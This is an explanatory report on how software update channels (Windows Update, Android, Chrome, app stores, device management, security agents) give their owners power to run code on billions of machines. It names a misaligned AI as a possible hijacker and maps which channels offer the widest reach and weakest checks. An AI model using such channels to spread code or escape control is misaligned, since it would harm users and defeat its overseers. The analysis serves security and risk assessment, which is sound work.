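# How few software update channels can run code on most of the world's computers

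## What is an update channel, and what can its owner do to a machine?

Software suppliers keep changing their programs after people install them, to repair security flaws, fix errors and add features. Most computers and phones now receive and install new versions automatically. An update channel is the whole path by which a supplier delivers new code to installed software. It includes the systems that build the program, the signing step that marks it as genuine, the servers that distribute it, and the updater, a small program on the user's machine that fetches and installs it. The channel owner is the organisation that controls the channel, and one owner may control several. A product's install base is the number of devices on which it is actively used.

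Whoever controls an update channel has push authority, the power to run code on other people's machines through the channel without a fresh decision by the user. Browser makers, antivirus firms and operating system suppliers use this power routinely, nearly always to the user's benefit. Someone else could also take it over. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) counts software update services among the internet's central points of failure and names hackers, criminals and spy agencies as the likely attackers. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could be another. What any of them would gain depends on how many machines the channel reaches and what the delivered code is allowed to do there.

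### One update, from source code to installed program

Mozilla publishes unusually detailed documentation of the update channel for its Firefox browser, so an ordinary Firefox release makes a good example. According to Mozilla's *Update Implementation*, a release starts on a build server, which turns the programmers' source code into installers and update files. Developers with permission to change the source could alter the program at this stage, and so could whoever administers the source repository or the build machines. Outsiders have broken into both kinds of system at other organizations. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software production, lists an attack that put two malicious changes on the server holding the source code of the programming language PHP, and another that planted a program on the build platform of the software firm SolarWinds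 to tamper with each build.

The next step, code signing, attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a machine can check who released it and that nobody has altered it since. The signing key is the secret number that produces these signatures. The user's existing copy of the program contains a matching public number, which can check signatures but cannot make them. According to Mozilla's *Signing*, signing is a separate task partly to limit which machines can access the keys, and the keys for public releases have the tightest restrictions.

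Guarding the key does not settle who can get a file signed. Scriptworker's *Chain of Trust*, the manual for the software that runs Mozilla's sensitive release tasks, explains that someone with release-signing permission could otherwise have any file at all signed with the release keys. Mozilla therefore added an automatic check that traces every signing request back, task by task, to the source code it claims to come from, and that stops the job if a link fails. The keys themselves have moved too. In the early days, as the release engineer Ben Hearsum, in *A Brief History of Code Signing at Mozilla*, recalls, they lived on a USB stick that a colleague had to plug in by hand in Mountain View. Later they sat on signing servers that release engineers could access directly, and by the end of 2019 Mozilla had moved all signing except that for Macs to a service that keeps keys in tamper-resistant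 hardware. (A thief with a copy of a key could sign files elsewhere, but would still need some way to deliver them.)

The signed file then goes to the download servers, and its description, including its size and a digital fingerprint, goes to Balrog, the server that decides which copy of Firefox gets which update. Staff first point test channels at the new release and run checks on it. According to Mozilla's *Balrog in Release Promotion*, several parties must approve the change before the release goes live. Hearsum explains in *Rings of Power* that this rule exists because updates "deliver arbitrary code to users". When he wrote, most people with access to Balrog had unrestricted control over at least one product, so one hijacked account or rogue employee could have sent users malicious code. Under a Mozilla release checklist, staff also offer the new version to 25% of users first, which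 limits the harm from a bad release if somebody notices in time.

Firefox periodically sends Balrog a request with details of the browser and the system it runs on, and gets back a link to a suitable file (Mozilla, 2024). Because the answer depends on those details, a channel owner can send different code to different machines. Syta and colleagues worry that a government or a criminal group might coerce or bribe a vendor into sending a doctored update to a few chosen users. Whoever runs the download servers, or the network in between, could also try to swap the file in transit. This should fail because the updater program on the user's machine checks the signature before it installs anything, as Mozilla's *Software Update:MAR Signing and Verification* describes. At the next restart, the updater replaces the old files and relaunches the browser, and the user may see a prompt to restart or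 no notice at all.

The signature check detects changes made to the file after signing, but not changes made before it. If someone alters the code before signing, the altered version gets the supplier's genuine signature and every installed copy of the software will accept it. Requiring extra signatories adds limited protection, because people who approve releases rarely inspect the code and mostly trust what the engineering team gives them.

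### What the code may do once it runs

Privilege is what the operating system allows a piece of code to do. A phone app has little privilege because it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can reach only its own files and whatever else the user has allowed, such as the camera or the contact list. If the maker of a weather app pushed hostile code, that code would have the app's permissions and would need a flaw in the operating system to get any further.

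An ordinary desktop program usually has the rights of the logged-in user. It can open, change or send most of the documents that the user can, even those unrelated to its purpose. A word processor or chat program installed for one user typically runs with these rights.

Code with administrator privilege can also install programs, change settings for every user and modify other software. Windows normally shows a prompt before it grants such rights. Mozilla installs a helper, the Mozilla Maintenance Service, so that Firefox users accept that prompt only when they install the browser, not at every update. The updater can then start the service, which checks that the updater carries Mozilla's signature and runs it with raised privilege. This procedure also runs some code from the new version with the same rights. Firefox therefore normally runs as an ordinary program, but its update channel can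 act as an administrator, and push authority depends on the channel's privilege level.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below all of this and controls memory, hardware and every other program. Drivers, which let the system work with a device or service, often run in the kernel. Parts of many security agents, programs that watch a machine for attacks and need to see everything else on it, run there too. Other software can do little to restrain kernel code, and a serious error in it halts the whole computer. In July 2024, one flawed update to the security company CrowdStrike's Falcon agent crashed over 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack, a trade publication.

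### Code, data and settings

CrowdStrike had not changed Falcon's program code that day. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. New versions of the agent, which contain code, went through staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content" is a file of fields and values that tells the agent which behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike says it "is not code or a kernel driver". The customers' version settings did not hold these files back. CrowdStrike released a faulty one at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the new type of rule, which defined 21 input fields, and the code that handled it, which supplied fewer. The agent tried to read a missing value, and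 this crashed Windows.

Data can do serious damage by changing how installed code behaves. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan, gave another example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017). Antivirus software at a Rhode Island hospital mistook an essential Windows file for malware, the admission systems stopped, and the hospital turned away everyone except patients with gunshot wounds. But a data file can normally trigger only what the receiving program's existing code can do: block, delete, report, or crash. To run their own program, attackers would need a flaw that causes data to be executed as instructions, whereas a code update can run new code without such a flaw.

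Remote settings are a third way to change how software behaves. Google's Chrome browser fetches a configuration file every 30 minutes and each time it starts, according to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*. Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* explains that the file can switch features on or off; the features are already in the browser. *These are the 1,554 command line switches and 4,824 feature flags* (2026), a catalogue drawn from Chrome's open-source base, gives an idea of how many switches a modern browser contains, though Google may not control all of them remotely. A setting cannot add new code, but it can change what the installed code does within the hour, so inspecting a new version on the day it arrives does not fully show how it will behave a week later.

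### Why updating became automatic

Suppliers took on this power because leaving updates to users was worse. In *The Evil Side of Automatic Software Updates*, the technology journalist Simson Garfinkel (2006) wrote, "Unpatched computers don't last very long in the wild." Although his column was about the dangers of updaters, he told readers to install updates aggressively or keep their machines off the network. Suppliers also couldn't count on users to act on warnings. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog the summary of a study that used Google's server logs to follow the browsers of about 75% of the world's internet users for over a year. The study found that default settings and the ease of the built-in updater mostly determined who was up to date. Most Firefox users had a new version within three days, but the share on the latest version never passed 80%. For Opera,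 it never passed 46%.

Someone who installs a program by hand has to trust the supplier on that day, but if the program updates itself, they have to trust the supplier, its staff and its security for as long as the program stays on the machine. *The giant security hole in auto-updating software*, an essay by the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton that was online by February 2007, compares this to leaving a copy of the office keys with the vendor. Templeton thought it was worse in one respect, because a burglar can use a door key in only one place at a time. He had begun to worry over PointCast, an early news program with automatic updates and about a million users. When he asked the manager of the building that housed its servers how many of his fingers a mafioso would have to break to get in, the manager said that a threat would be enough.

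### Two early warnings

In August 2003, subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list on software flaws, argued under the subject line "Windows Update: A single point of failure for the world's economy?" They had heard that Microsoft might turn on automatic updating by default or make it compulsory. One participant said he knew of no patch that had shut down every system. Stefano Zanero (2003), a security researcher, replied that some patches had still been deeply troubling, and that the certificate company Verisign had once wrongly issued a certificate in Microsoft's name. He thought a worldwide automatic updater was a considerable security risk.

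Paul Schmehl (2003), a security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, asked whether it was any riskier than the updaters that came with Linux and BSD, the free alternatives to Windows. "A lot more," Zanero answered, because nobody had switched those on by default, far fewer people used them, and the free systems differed so much that one bad patch could not hit them all. (A well-known paper on software monoculture took up that last point within weeks.) Kurt Seifried (2003) added that a Linux administrator could easily undo a bad update, while a Windows service pack was more or less all or nothing. Barry Fitzgerald (2003) objected to automatic updating only if the machine's owner could not turn it off.

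Others in the thread disagreed. Andrew Gideon (2003) quoted a *Washington Post* article that said the danger of a patch wrecking Windows was tiny compared with the danger of running Windows without it. When someone argued that users of free software could at least read the source code, Schmehl called this "hogwash". He said he knew only one person who could audit source code, and that he couldn't do it himself. Signatures didn't help either, he wrote, because they confirm only that the user has received what the developers meant to send.

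Most of the thread was about bad patches. Hardly anyone discussed a hostile takeover of the channel, and Zanero himself thought it was pointless for people who already ran Microsoft's closed-source system to worry about what its patches might contain. His reasons for singling out Windows Update have held up better than that remark. Default installation, a huge user base and little variety between machines make any channel valuable to an attacker, whoever owns it. His point that the alternatives were voluntary was weaker, because it described the habits of 2003.

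The other warning came from an experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Fu and two graduate researchers, Anthony Bellissimo and John Burgess, examined how popular programs fetched their updates. *Secure Software Updates* (Bellissimo, Burgess and Fu, 2006) reported that many relied on nobody tampering with the network. The worst case was a McAfee antivirus product that updated itself every night on Macs. It did not check signatures on what it downloaded, and Fu (2009) later recalled that his students used the nightly update to gain root access, the Unix term for unlimited control of a machine.

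The CERT Coordination Center's *McAfee Virex fails to properly authenticate the source of updates* (2007), an entry in a public register of software flaws, shows that McAfee learned of the problem in December 2005 and published a fix in February 2006. McAfee said there that the attack was "quite complicated" because the attacker would need to control all traffic between the victim and the internet. Garfinkel thought it was much easier, and he considered the missing signature check a design failure by a company whose business was knowing about such threats. He and McAfee also differed somewhat on the extent of the flaw. McAfee told him that it affected only a small piece of old code in Virex, its Mac product, but the company's bulletin also listed a version of VirusScan.

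The students impersonated McAfee's update server to a machine whose traffic they controlled, without breaking into McAfee itself. An attacker using this method could compromise only the computers on one network. Properly implemented signature checks prevent this attack, but they don't stop an intruder who has reached the supplier's own build system or can approve its releases. That intruder could compromise every computer with the software installed.

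## How many devices do operating system, browser and app store channels reach?

The largest suppliers' channels reach billions of machines. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 April 2026 that more than 1.6 billion Windows devices were active each month. Apple (2026) announced in January that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were active. Apple did not break down this total, which includes iPhones, Macs and its other products.

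Google mostly publishes counts of users rather than devices. In *I/O 2026*, the text of the chief executive's speech at Google's developer conference in May, Pichai (2026) claimed that 13 products had over a billion users each, and that five of them had more than 3 billion. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) places the Android phone operating system and the Chrome browser among the five. It lists Google Play, the app store on most Android phones outside China, among the other eight. In August, 9to5Google (2026) again reported that Play had more than a billion users. Google's *The Android Show* (2025) also gave a device count for Android of more than 3 billion in over 190 countries.

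Play probably reaches many more phones than its place in the list suggests. Google may count as users only the people who open the store, but Play updates apps in the background even if nobody opens it. Google took its 2019 count of 2.5 billion active Android devices from Play's own statistics, according to The Verge's *There are now 2.5 billion active Android devices* (2019), so all of those devices had the store. Play's install base is therefore probably close to Google's count of Android devices.

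| Channel | Owner | Latest published reach | Date | Source | Highest privilege | Do updates install by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Update | Microsoft | Over 1.6 billion monthly active devices | April 2026 | Microsoft | Kernel | Yes |
| Apple system software | Apple | Over 2.5 billion active devices of all kinds | January 2026 | Apple | Kernel | Usually; the owner chooses during setup |
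| Android system software | Phone makers; Google for some parts | Over 3 billion users | May 2026 | Neowin | Kernel for phone makers; selected system parts for Google | Google's parts, yes; full versions vary by maker |
| Chrome | Google | Over 3 billion users | May 2026 | Neowin | Administrator on many PCs; sandboxed app on phones | Yes |
| Google Play | Google | Over 1 billion users | August 2026 | 9to5Google | Installs, replaces and removes apps, which run in sandboxes | Yes |

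Microsoft's Edge browser and Apple's App Store have no separate rows because Edge comes with Windows and the App Store comes with Apple's devices. Adding the rows together would double-count devices, since Chrome runs on many of those in the first three rows.

### Why usage shares are a poor guide

Most published comparisons of operating systems and browsers are based on shares of web traffic. The best known come from Statcounter, a web analytics company with tracking code on more than a million websites. Each time someone loads a page on one of these sites, the browser sends a user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and usually the operating system. Statcounter removes the automated visits it can recognise and publishes each product's share of the remaining page views, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

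Statcounter defends counting page views rather than visitors with the example of someone who loads one page in Browser A and 500 in Browser B on the same day. A count of visitors would give each browser half, while a count of page views gives Browser B over 99%. Page views suit a website designer deciding which browser to test first. For measuring push authority, even a count of visitors would be more accurate, because the company that makes Browser A can still send code to that computer. Microsoft, for example, can update Edge on PCs whose users do all their browsing in Chrome.

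Phones and computers also produce different amounts of web traffic. Across all devices, Statcounter gave Android 35.87% of use and Windows 31.37% in February 2026, according to PUPUWEB (2026). These shares are nearly equal, but Google's and Microsoft's own counts suggest almost two Android devices for every Windows device.

Statcounter's sample also does not match the geographic distribution of the world's internet users. In July 2022 it recorded 432 million page views from Turkey, 213 million from China and 171 million from Taiwan. Statcounter does not adjust for population, so Turkey had twice as much influence on the world figures as China did. Its *Understanding Browser Usage Share Data* argues that there is no current and consistent source of data on internet use for calculating weights, and that bad weights would make the results worse. This is a fair reason to publish the raw numbers,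 and readers can apply their own weights.

The 2026 figures show how misleading usage share can be as a measure of device numbers. Statcounter's Windows share of desktop use was 66.83% in February and had fallen to 56.55% by June, according to Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share for the First* (2026). If the total number of computers in use had stayed the same, that fall would mean roughly 250 million Windows machines had dropped out of use in four months. Microsoft announced its figure of 1.6 billion in the middle of that period.

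Part of the fall came from machines that Statcounter could not identify. The "unknown" share rose from 16.59% to about 21%, which accounts for at most half of what Windows lost. Among page views with an identified operating system, Windows still fell from about 80% to 72%, while Apple's and Linux's shares grew. Some Linuxiac readers suspected that the unknown traffic came from Linux users who hide their operating system, while one thought it came mostly from automated programs that don't report one. The published shares don't distinguish between the two.

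Even the identified systems can have misleading labels. In June, Statcounter listed "OS X" at 11.89% and "macOS" separately at 4.48%, although Apple dropped the name OS X in 2016. One of the same readers pointed out that Apple deliberately makes its browser report an old system version so that websites learn less about the user.

Other jumps look just as doubtful. Windows Central's *Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row* (2026) reported that Windows 11 rose from 50.73% of Windows use in December to 72.78% in February. Applied to Microsoft's count, that rise would mean about 350 million machines switched in two months. Microsoft had recently ended ordinary support for Windows 10, so some people were certainly upgrading, but probably not at that rate. HotHardware's *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven* reports that Statcounter had earlier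 retracted data showing that the share of Windows 7, a system long out of support, had jumped from 0.88% to 9.61%.

Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for websites, offers a second measure. More than 10% of all websites connect through its network, according to its *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4*. Because Cloudflare handles the requests itself, visitors cannot hide from it by blocking tracking code, but it still relies on what browsers report about themselves. Its main browser ranking also leaves out web pages opened inside other apps, although these "make up a huge chunk of the data".

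Windows Latest (2026) used Cloudflare's public data site to compare desktop traffic from North America with and without bots. Among human traffic, Windows had around 65%, Apple's system 28% and Linux 4.7%. With bots included, Linux averaged 16% and Windows fell to the mid-50s, close to Statcounter's world figure for June. The two measures cover different regions, but their similarity suggests that bots may also explain some of the fall in Statcounter's Windows figure, if Statcounter's filter missed them.

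Cloudflare's filter for human traffic makes mistakes too. Slashdot's *Linux Desktop Use Surged To 22% On One Workday, Cloudflare Data Shows* relays a ZDNet article about a single Monday in July when Linux reached 22% of the traffic classed as human. Bots misclassified as people are a much more likely cause than ZDNet's explanation, that people were returning to work after a holiday. Something similar may have happened in September, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), a market-data firm's analysis of Cloudflare's numbers. Bots rose from 33% to 40% of all requests over the month, and Android fell from 34.56% to 30.35% of the traffic that Cloudflare still classed as human. That is a drop of about an eighth in four weeks, too fast to be explained by people giving up their Android phones.

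Statcounter gave Chrome 75.23% of desktop use in March, according to a profile of the browser hosted by Google, while TechnologyChecker found 67.88% in Cloudflare's data for July to September. Chrome's share includes some browsers whose updates Google does not control. Statcounter examined three newer browsers, Perplexity's Comet, The Browser Company's Dia and OpenAI's Atlas, and found that all three identify as Chrome.

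The suppliers' own device counts are therefore a better starting point for estimating how many devices each can push updates to, even though companies choose which numbers to announce and seldom define them precisely. Traffic shares are more useful for comparing places, where the differences are often too large for these errors to explain. In 2025, Android's share of mobile traffic was as high as 97% in one country, and Apple's was as high as 70% in another, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review*. An attacker who controlled one phone operating system would reach a very different share of the population in each country.

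### Who can update what on an Android phone

Microsoft updates Windows on a PC regardless of who built it, while several companies share the work of updating Android. Google writes the core of the system and publishes most of the source code. A chip maker such as Qualcomm or MediaTek adapts it to its processors and supplies drivers and firmware, the low-level code inside components such as the cellular modem. The phone maker, such as Samsung or Xiaomi, adds its own programs, signs the result with its own key and sends it to its phones. In some countries the mobile network also tests the update and can delay it.

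The phone maker has the most control, because its updates can replace everything down to the kernel. The chip maker usually cannot send updates directly to the phone. A hostile change in its drivers could reach many brands of phone, but only after each phone maker had built it into a release, which can take months, and some older phones would never receive it. The same is true of changes that Google makes to the core system, except on its own Pixel phones, where Google is also the phone maker.

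Android updates were long slow and patchy, so Google took over updating a growing part of the system. It does this partly through Google Play Services, a background program with wide permissions that many apps rely on for functions such as location and notifications. Google updates the program through Google Play, normally without notifying the user.

Since Android 10, released in 2019, Google has also been able to replace selected parts of the operating system through Google Play system updates, without the phone maker issuing a new version of the system. The phone downloads the new parts and starts using them after a restart. With Android 12, Google added the runtime, which executes the code of nearly every app, to the parts it can replace. Google still cannot send a new kernel to a Samsung phone this way, but whoever can change the runtime can affect almost everything the user does on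 the phone.

At least two companies therefore control powerful update channels to an ordinary Samsung phone. Samsung can replace the whole system, and Google can change important parts of it on all brands of phone at once. App makers can also send updates, but their code runs with much lower privilege.

### Phones in China

Google Play is largely absent from mainland China, and phones sold there normally come without Google's other services. Phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor install their own app stores instead. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, runs another large store. A Chinese phone maker with its own store can update both the system and the apps, while elsewhere Google and the phone makers divide those powers. The same brands sell phones with Google Play abroad, so Google can send updates to a Xiaomi phone bought in India but usually not to one bought in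 Beijing.

Huawei has gone further and replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS NEXT. According to Safekipedia's *Usage share of operating systems*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Huawei has sold its new devices in China only with this system since 2025, and it became the country's best-selling phone brand in the first quarter of 2026. HarmonyOS NEXT does not run Android apps, so developers have to write separate versions and distribute them through Huawei's store. Huawei therefore controls both the operating system and the app store on these devices, much as Apple does on its own.

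The global totals cover little of the Chinese Android market. Google took its 2019 Android count from Play, so it left out devices without Play, and its newer totals probably do too if the method is the same. Statcounter's Chinese sample is too small to fill this gap. A takeover of Google's channels would miss most phones in China, and no single Chinese company's channel would reach all of them.

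### iPhones and Macs

Apple writes the iPhone's operating system, designs its main processor, signs its system updates and runs its app store. In most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app. European Union law has required Apple to allow other stores there since 2024, but Apple still checks and signs the apps they distribute.

On most iPhones, Chrome has to display web pages with WebKit, the engine that Apple builds for its own browser, Safari. Apple updates WebKit as part of the operating system, while Google updates Chrome's menus and the other features around the engine. Chrome accounts for 25.1% of browsing on iPhones and iPads, compared with 57.9% on Macs, according to TechnologyChecker's analysis of Cloudflare data.

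Mac owners can install programs from any website, and many of these programs have their own updaters. If a Mac has Chrome and an office suite from another company, several companies can send code to it, some with the power to act as administrator. Apple has the most power of these companies because it controls the kernel and can stop a program from opening by withdrawing the approval it gives to software from outside its store. But an intruder could run code on the Mac through another supplier's updater instead of Apple's.

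### What an app store can do to other companies' apps

An app store delivers updates for millions of programs that its owner did not write. Android originally limited this power. A phone accepts a new version of an app only if it is signed with the same key as the old one. As long as only the developer had that key, a store could refuse or remove an app, but it could not issue an altered version that phones would accept as an update.

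Since August 2021 Google has required new apps on Play to use Play App Signing, in which Google holds the app's signing key. The developer uploads the app with a separate key that only proves who sent it. Google then produces a version suited to each type of phone, signs it and distributes it. This protects developers, who previously could never update an app again if they lost its signing key, and it gives users smaller downloads.

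Under this arrangement, someone in control of Google's signing and distribution systems could also replace a bank's app without access to the bank's own systems. The phone would treat the false version as an ordinary update and give it the old version's permissions and stored data. Google lets developers add a second signature over their code so that outsiders can detect changes, but phones do not check this optional signature when they install the app. Apple likewise signs the apps in its store before iPhones receive them.

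A store's operator can also use it to remove or install software on phones without a request from their owners. In March 2011, after malicious apps had got into Google's store, then called Android Market, Google announced that it was deleting them remotely from the affected phones. It also used the store to install a security program on those phones to undo the damage.

The sandbox would normally confine a false update to that one app's data and permissions. But many people keep their messages, photographs and payments in a handful of apps, so an attacker who controlled those apps could do serious harm without access to the kernel. App makers often include other companies' code in their products, which lets those companies run code on the phone too.

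### Other companies' programs in Windows Update

Windows has never depended on a store to the same extent. Most large desktop programs come with their own updaters, each with its own schedule and notices and sometimes its own administrator rights. But Windows Update has long delivered hardware makers' drivers, an important kind of code from other companies.

In May 2025 Microsoft announced a plan to bring ordinary programs into Windows Update as well, and invited developers to try an early version of the Windows Update orchestration platform. A developer registers a program with Windows, which then decides when to run its updates, based partly on whether someone is using the computer and whether it is plugged in. Users see one style of notice and one update history. Microsoft designed the platform for older desktop programs as well as those in its newer package format. It presented the platform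 as a remedy for separate updaters, which can compete for processor time and make it hard for administrators to see what is out of date.

The plan would give Microsoft little new technical power, since it can already change anything on a Windows PC. Its effect on the number of channels depends on who supplies and signs the files. If each software company keeps its own servers and keys, an intruder in one of those companies could still send malicious code to its customers, and Windows would only control when it was installed. Microsoft might be able to halt a bad update for everyone if it noticed in time. If suppliers also came to rely on Microsoft for delivery or signing, fewer systems would need protection, but a single break-in at Microsoft could then let an intruder tamper with their programs, just as one at Google could with a bank's app.

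## Which other programs can push code to office and government machines?

An office laptop has the same update channels as a home computer, plus those of the programs the employer adds. Some of these programs run with more privilege than a browser. But the employer's administrators can postpone many updates or test them on a few machines first.

### Everyday work programs

Most office laptops have an office suite, a document reader and at least one program for video meetings. On Windows, a background service with administrator rights updates Microsoft 365, much as Mozilla's does for Firefox. Administrators can choose a schedule that delays new features by months, or turn off automatic updates and distribute new versions themselves. Adobe's Acrobat Reader has a similar service and gives administrators a similar choice.

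Meeting programs such as Zoom vary more in the rights their updaters have. A copy that someone installs just for themselves runs and updates with that person's rights, while a copy installed for everyone on the machine usually has an updater with administrator rights. Employers can postpone new versions only for a while, because the companies that run the services eventually refuse connections from old versions. Meeting programs already have permission to use the microphone and camera, so a hostile update could use them to eavesdrop.

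Programmers' editors usually run with the user's rights. But editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code accept extensions, small add-on programs written by thousands of outside developers. Extensions update automatically by default and can do whatever the editor can do, although an employer can restrict which ones its staff install. A programmer's ordinary rights often include permission to change the company's source code, so a hostile extension on the laptop of a programmer at a software supplier could give an attacker a way into that supplier's own update channel.

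### Device management and remote support

Device management software lets an organisation install programs and settings on all its machines from one console. Microsoft's Intune is a leading example. Each laptop regularly checks a server for instructions and carries them out, usually with administrator rights, and its user normally can't refuse. The organisation's own administrators decide when most changes take effect.

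The vendor and anyone who holds the customer's administrator account can therefore both push code through the same product. Intune runs on Microsoft's servers, so an intruder in control of the whole service could in principle send instructions to every customer's machines. If the customer runs the management server itself, as with some older products, the vendor's new code reaches that server only when the customer installs it. Someone with the customer's administrator account can reach only the machines managed from that account, but doesn't need a signing key or a doctored update to run code on them. Many small firms give this access to an IT contractor, whose staff may manage the machines of dozens of clients.

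Remote support tools such as TeamViewer divide authority in much the same way. They let a help desk see and operate a distant computer, and a copy set up for unattended use runs permanently with high privilege. The vendor can replace the program, but anyone with the help desk's login can use the version already installed, so postponing updates doesn't protect against a stolen login.

An attack on Stryker, a Michigan medical technology company, showed how much damage someone can do from the customer's side. Stryker (2026) told its customers that on 11 March an attacker had used Intune to wipe its internal systems, disabling laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Its account gives no sign of a break-in at Microsoft. The Iranian-backed group Handala claimed responsibility, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

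Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, estimated that the attack wiped tens of thousands of employee devices. The security firm SOCRadar cited the news site BleepingComputer, whose unnamed source said the attacker wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. Press reports suggest that the attacker took over one administrator account and used it to create another with wider powers, but SOCRadar cautions that Stryker has not publicly confirmed this.

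Stryker first said that the attacker had used no malware. It corrected this on 23 March in a notice to investors, *Customer Update* (2026), which said that the attacker had run commands from a malicious file to hide their activity. The file could not spread by itself, and the attacker still used Intune's normal functions to wipe the machines. The wiping disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it had a material effect on the company's first-quarter earnings, though Stryker did not expect one for the full year.

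Wiping a laptop does not run new code on it, but the same console can also install applications and run scripts, so an attacker who wanted to spy on Stryker's staff could probably have used it for that. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone wipes devices or changes applications and scripts. Mozilla uses a similar rule for Firefox releases. Such a rule should stop a thief with only one account, but it does not protect against an intruder at the vendor.

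### How concentrated are security agents?

Customers can usually hold back new versions of a security agent, but they have traditionally had less say over its data files. CrowdStrike gave its customers more control over these after its 2024 outage. (Microsoft is also working with security companies to move more of their software out of the kernel.)

Many agents also let security staff open a command line on a remote machine to investigate an attack or repair the damage. Some customers pay the agent's maker or another firm to do this work. That firm's staff may then be able to run commands on the customer's machines without changing the agent.

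The six largest vendors of these agents took 55.2% of corporate endpoint security revenue in 2022, up from 48.7% the year before, according to the market research firm IDC (Suby 2023, *Worldwide Corporate Endpoint Security Market Shares, 2022*). Microsoft had 18.9% and CrowdStrike 15.1%, followed by Trend Micro, Trellix, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks. "Endpoint" usually means a device at the edge of a network, such as a laptop or phone, but these figures also include servers.

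IDC counts products for computers and mobile devices as a separate, narrower market called "modern endpoint security". Microsoft had 22.4% of this market in 2022, CrowdStrike had 17.8%, and no other vendor had more than 7%. By Suby's figures, the four largest vendors took just over half of the revenue, and it takes the largest eleven to reach three-quarters.

Microsoft's lead is recent. In the year to June 2022, CrowdStrike had 17.7% of the market and Microsoft had 16.4%, according to CrowdStrike's *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022*. IDC put Microsoft at 25.8% for 2023, according to Microsoft's security blog, and a year later Microsoft announced a share of 28.6% for 2024.

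Gartner, another research firm, more recently estimated that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold about 40% of an $18 billion market, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market* (2026). IDC's figures for 2022 give the pair almost exactly the same combined share of the narrower market. But Gartner and IDC may define the market differently, so this is weak evidence that concentration has stopped growing.

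### Why revenue is a poor guide to machines

All these percentages are shares of revenue. If one vendor charges $60 a year per laptop and another charges $20, and both earn the same amount, the cheaper vendor can run code on three times as many laptops.

Bundling makes the difference harder to judge. In January 2022 Microsoft added a basic version of its corporate agent to a widely sold Microsoft 365 subscription, at no extra charge to existing subscribers. Some of them may have switched to Microsoft's agent, while others may have kept a rival's despite paying for a subscription that includes Microsoft's. Windows also comes with a free antivirus program, so Microsoft has security software on many PCs whose owners have never bought any.

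CrowdStrike's revenue can also grow without new machines, because it sells add-on modules. Suby reports that the share of its subscription customers with six or more modules rose from 24% to 39% in two years, and that revenue per customer also rose. Exchange rates affect the figures as well. IDC calculated that the market grew by 29.2% in 2022 at current exchange rates, but by 35.3% at constant ones. A vendor that sells mostly outside the United States could therefore lose share in a year when it gained machines.

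The 2024 outage gives a rough idea of how much CrowdStrike's share of revenue differs from its share of computers. The machines that crashed were only about half a percent of the Windows devices that Microsoft now counts. CrowdStrike's install base was certainly larger, because machines that were switched off or offline didn't crash. Its share of office machines must be higher too, because most home users don't buy its products. Still, CrowdStrike clearly had nothing close to 18% of all Windows computers. Microsoft also infers customer numbers from revenue on its blog, where it takes its 25.8% share as proof that more customers use its product than any other, which is quite possibly true but can't be proved from revenue.

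Market shares also vary with customer size, according to IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025), which divides customers into seven groups, from those with fewer than 100 protected devices to those with more than 10,000. It finds that no vendor dominates. The vendors' sales strategies probably explain some of this variation. Suby notes that Palo Alto Networks concentrates on large organisations, while Microsoft launched a version of its agent in 2022 for businesses with up to 300 users. An attacker might therefore need one vendor's channel to reach small firms and another's to reach large corporations.

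### What do government machines run?

The US government has tried, with limited success, to find out which software its agencies use most. For *Federal Software Licenses* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, asked 24 large federal agencies to name the five vendors with the most licences installed in July 2022. The agencies named 36 vendors, ten of which made up about 73% of the answers: Microsoft, Adobe, Salesforce, IBM, Oracle, McAfee, Cisco, ServiceNow, VMware and Google. Microsoft came first, and Nextgov's *Agencies are losing out on software savings, GAO finds* (2024) reports that it also came first in spending.

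GAO ranked vendors by how often agencies named them, so the 73% is not a share of installed software. A vendor with software on 2,000 computers at a small agency counted as much as one with software on 200,000 at a large one. Several of the ten also have little ability to push code to staff laptops. People mostly use Salesforce and ServiceNow through a browser, and much of what IBM and Oracle sell runs on servers.

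GAO could not determine which products were most widely used. The Department of Commerce listed about 140 Microsoft products without saying which had the most installations, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development listed about 180. The Department of Energy had 177,953 licences for a group of Microsoft products that included Office 365, Teams and Visio, but could not give a number for each product. GAO's data show that Microsoft is a major supplier across the government, but not how many machines each update channel reaches.

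The list also shows how the sale of a company can transfer control over government machines. The Department of Defense counted McAfee's products among its most widely used. An investment firm had already bought McAfee's business for large organisations in 2021, and the business had become part of Trellix, so the sale had probably given a new owner control of this update channel.

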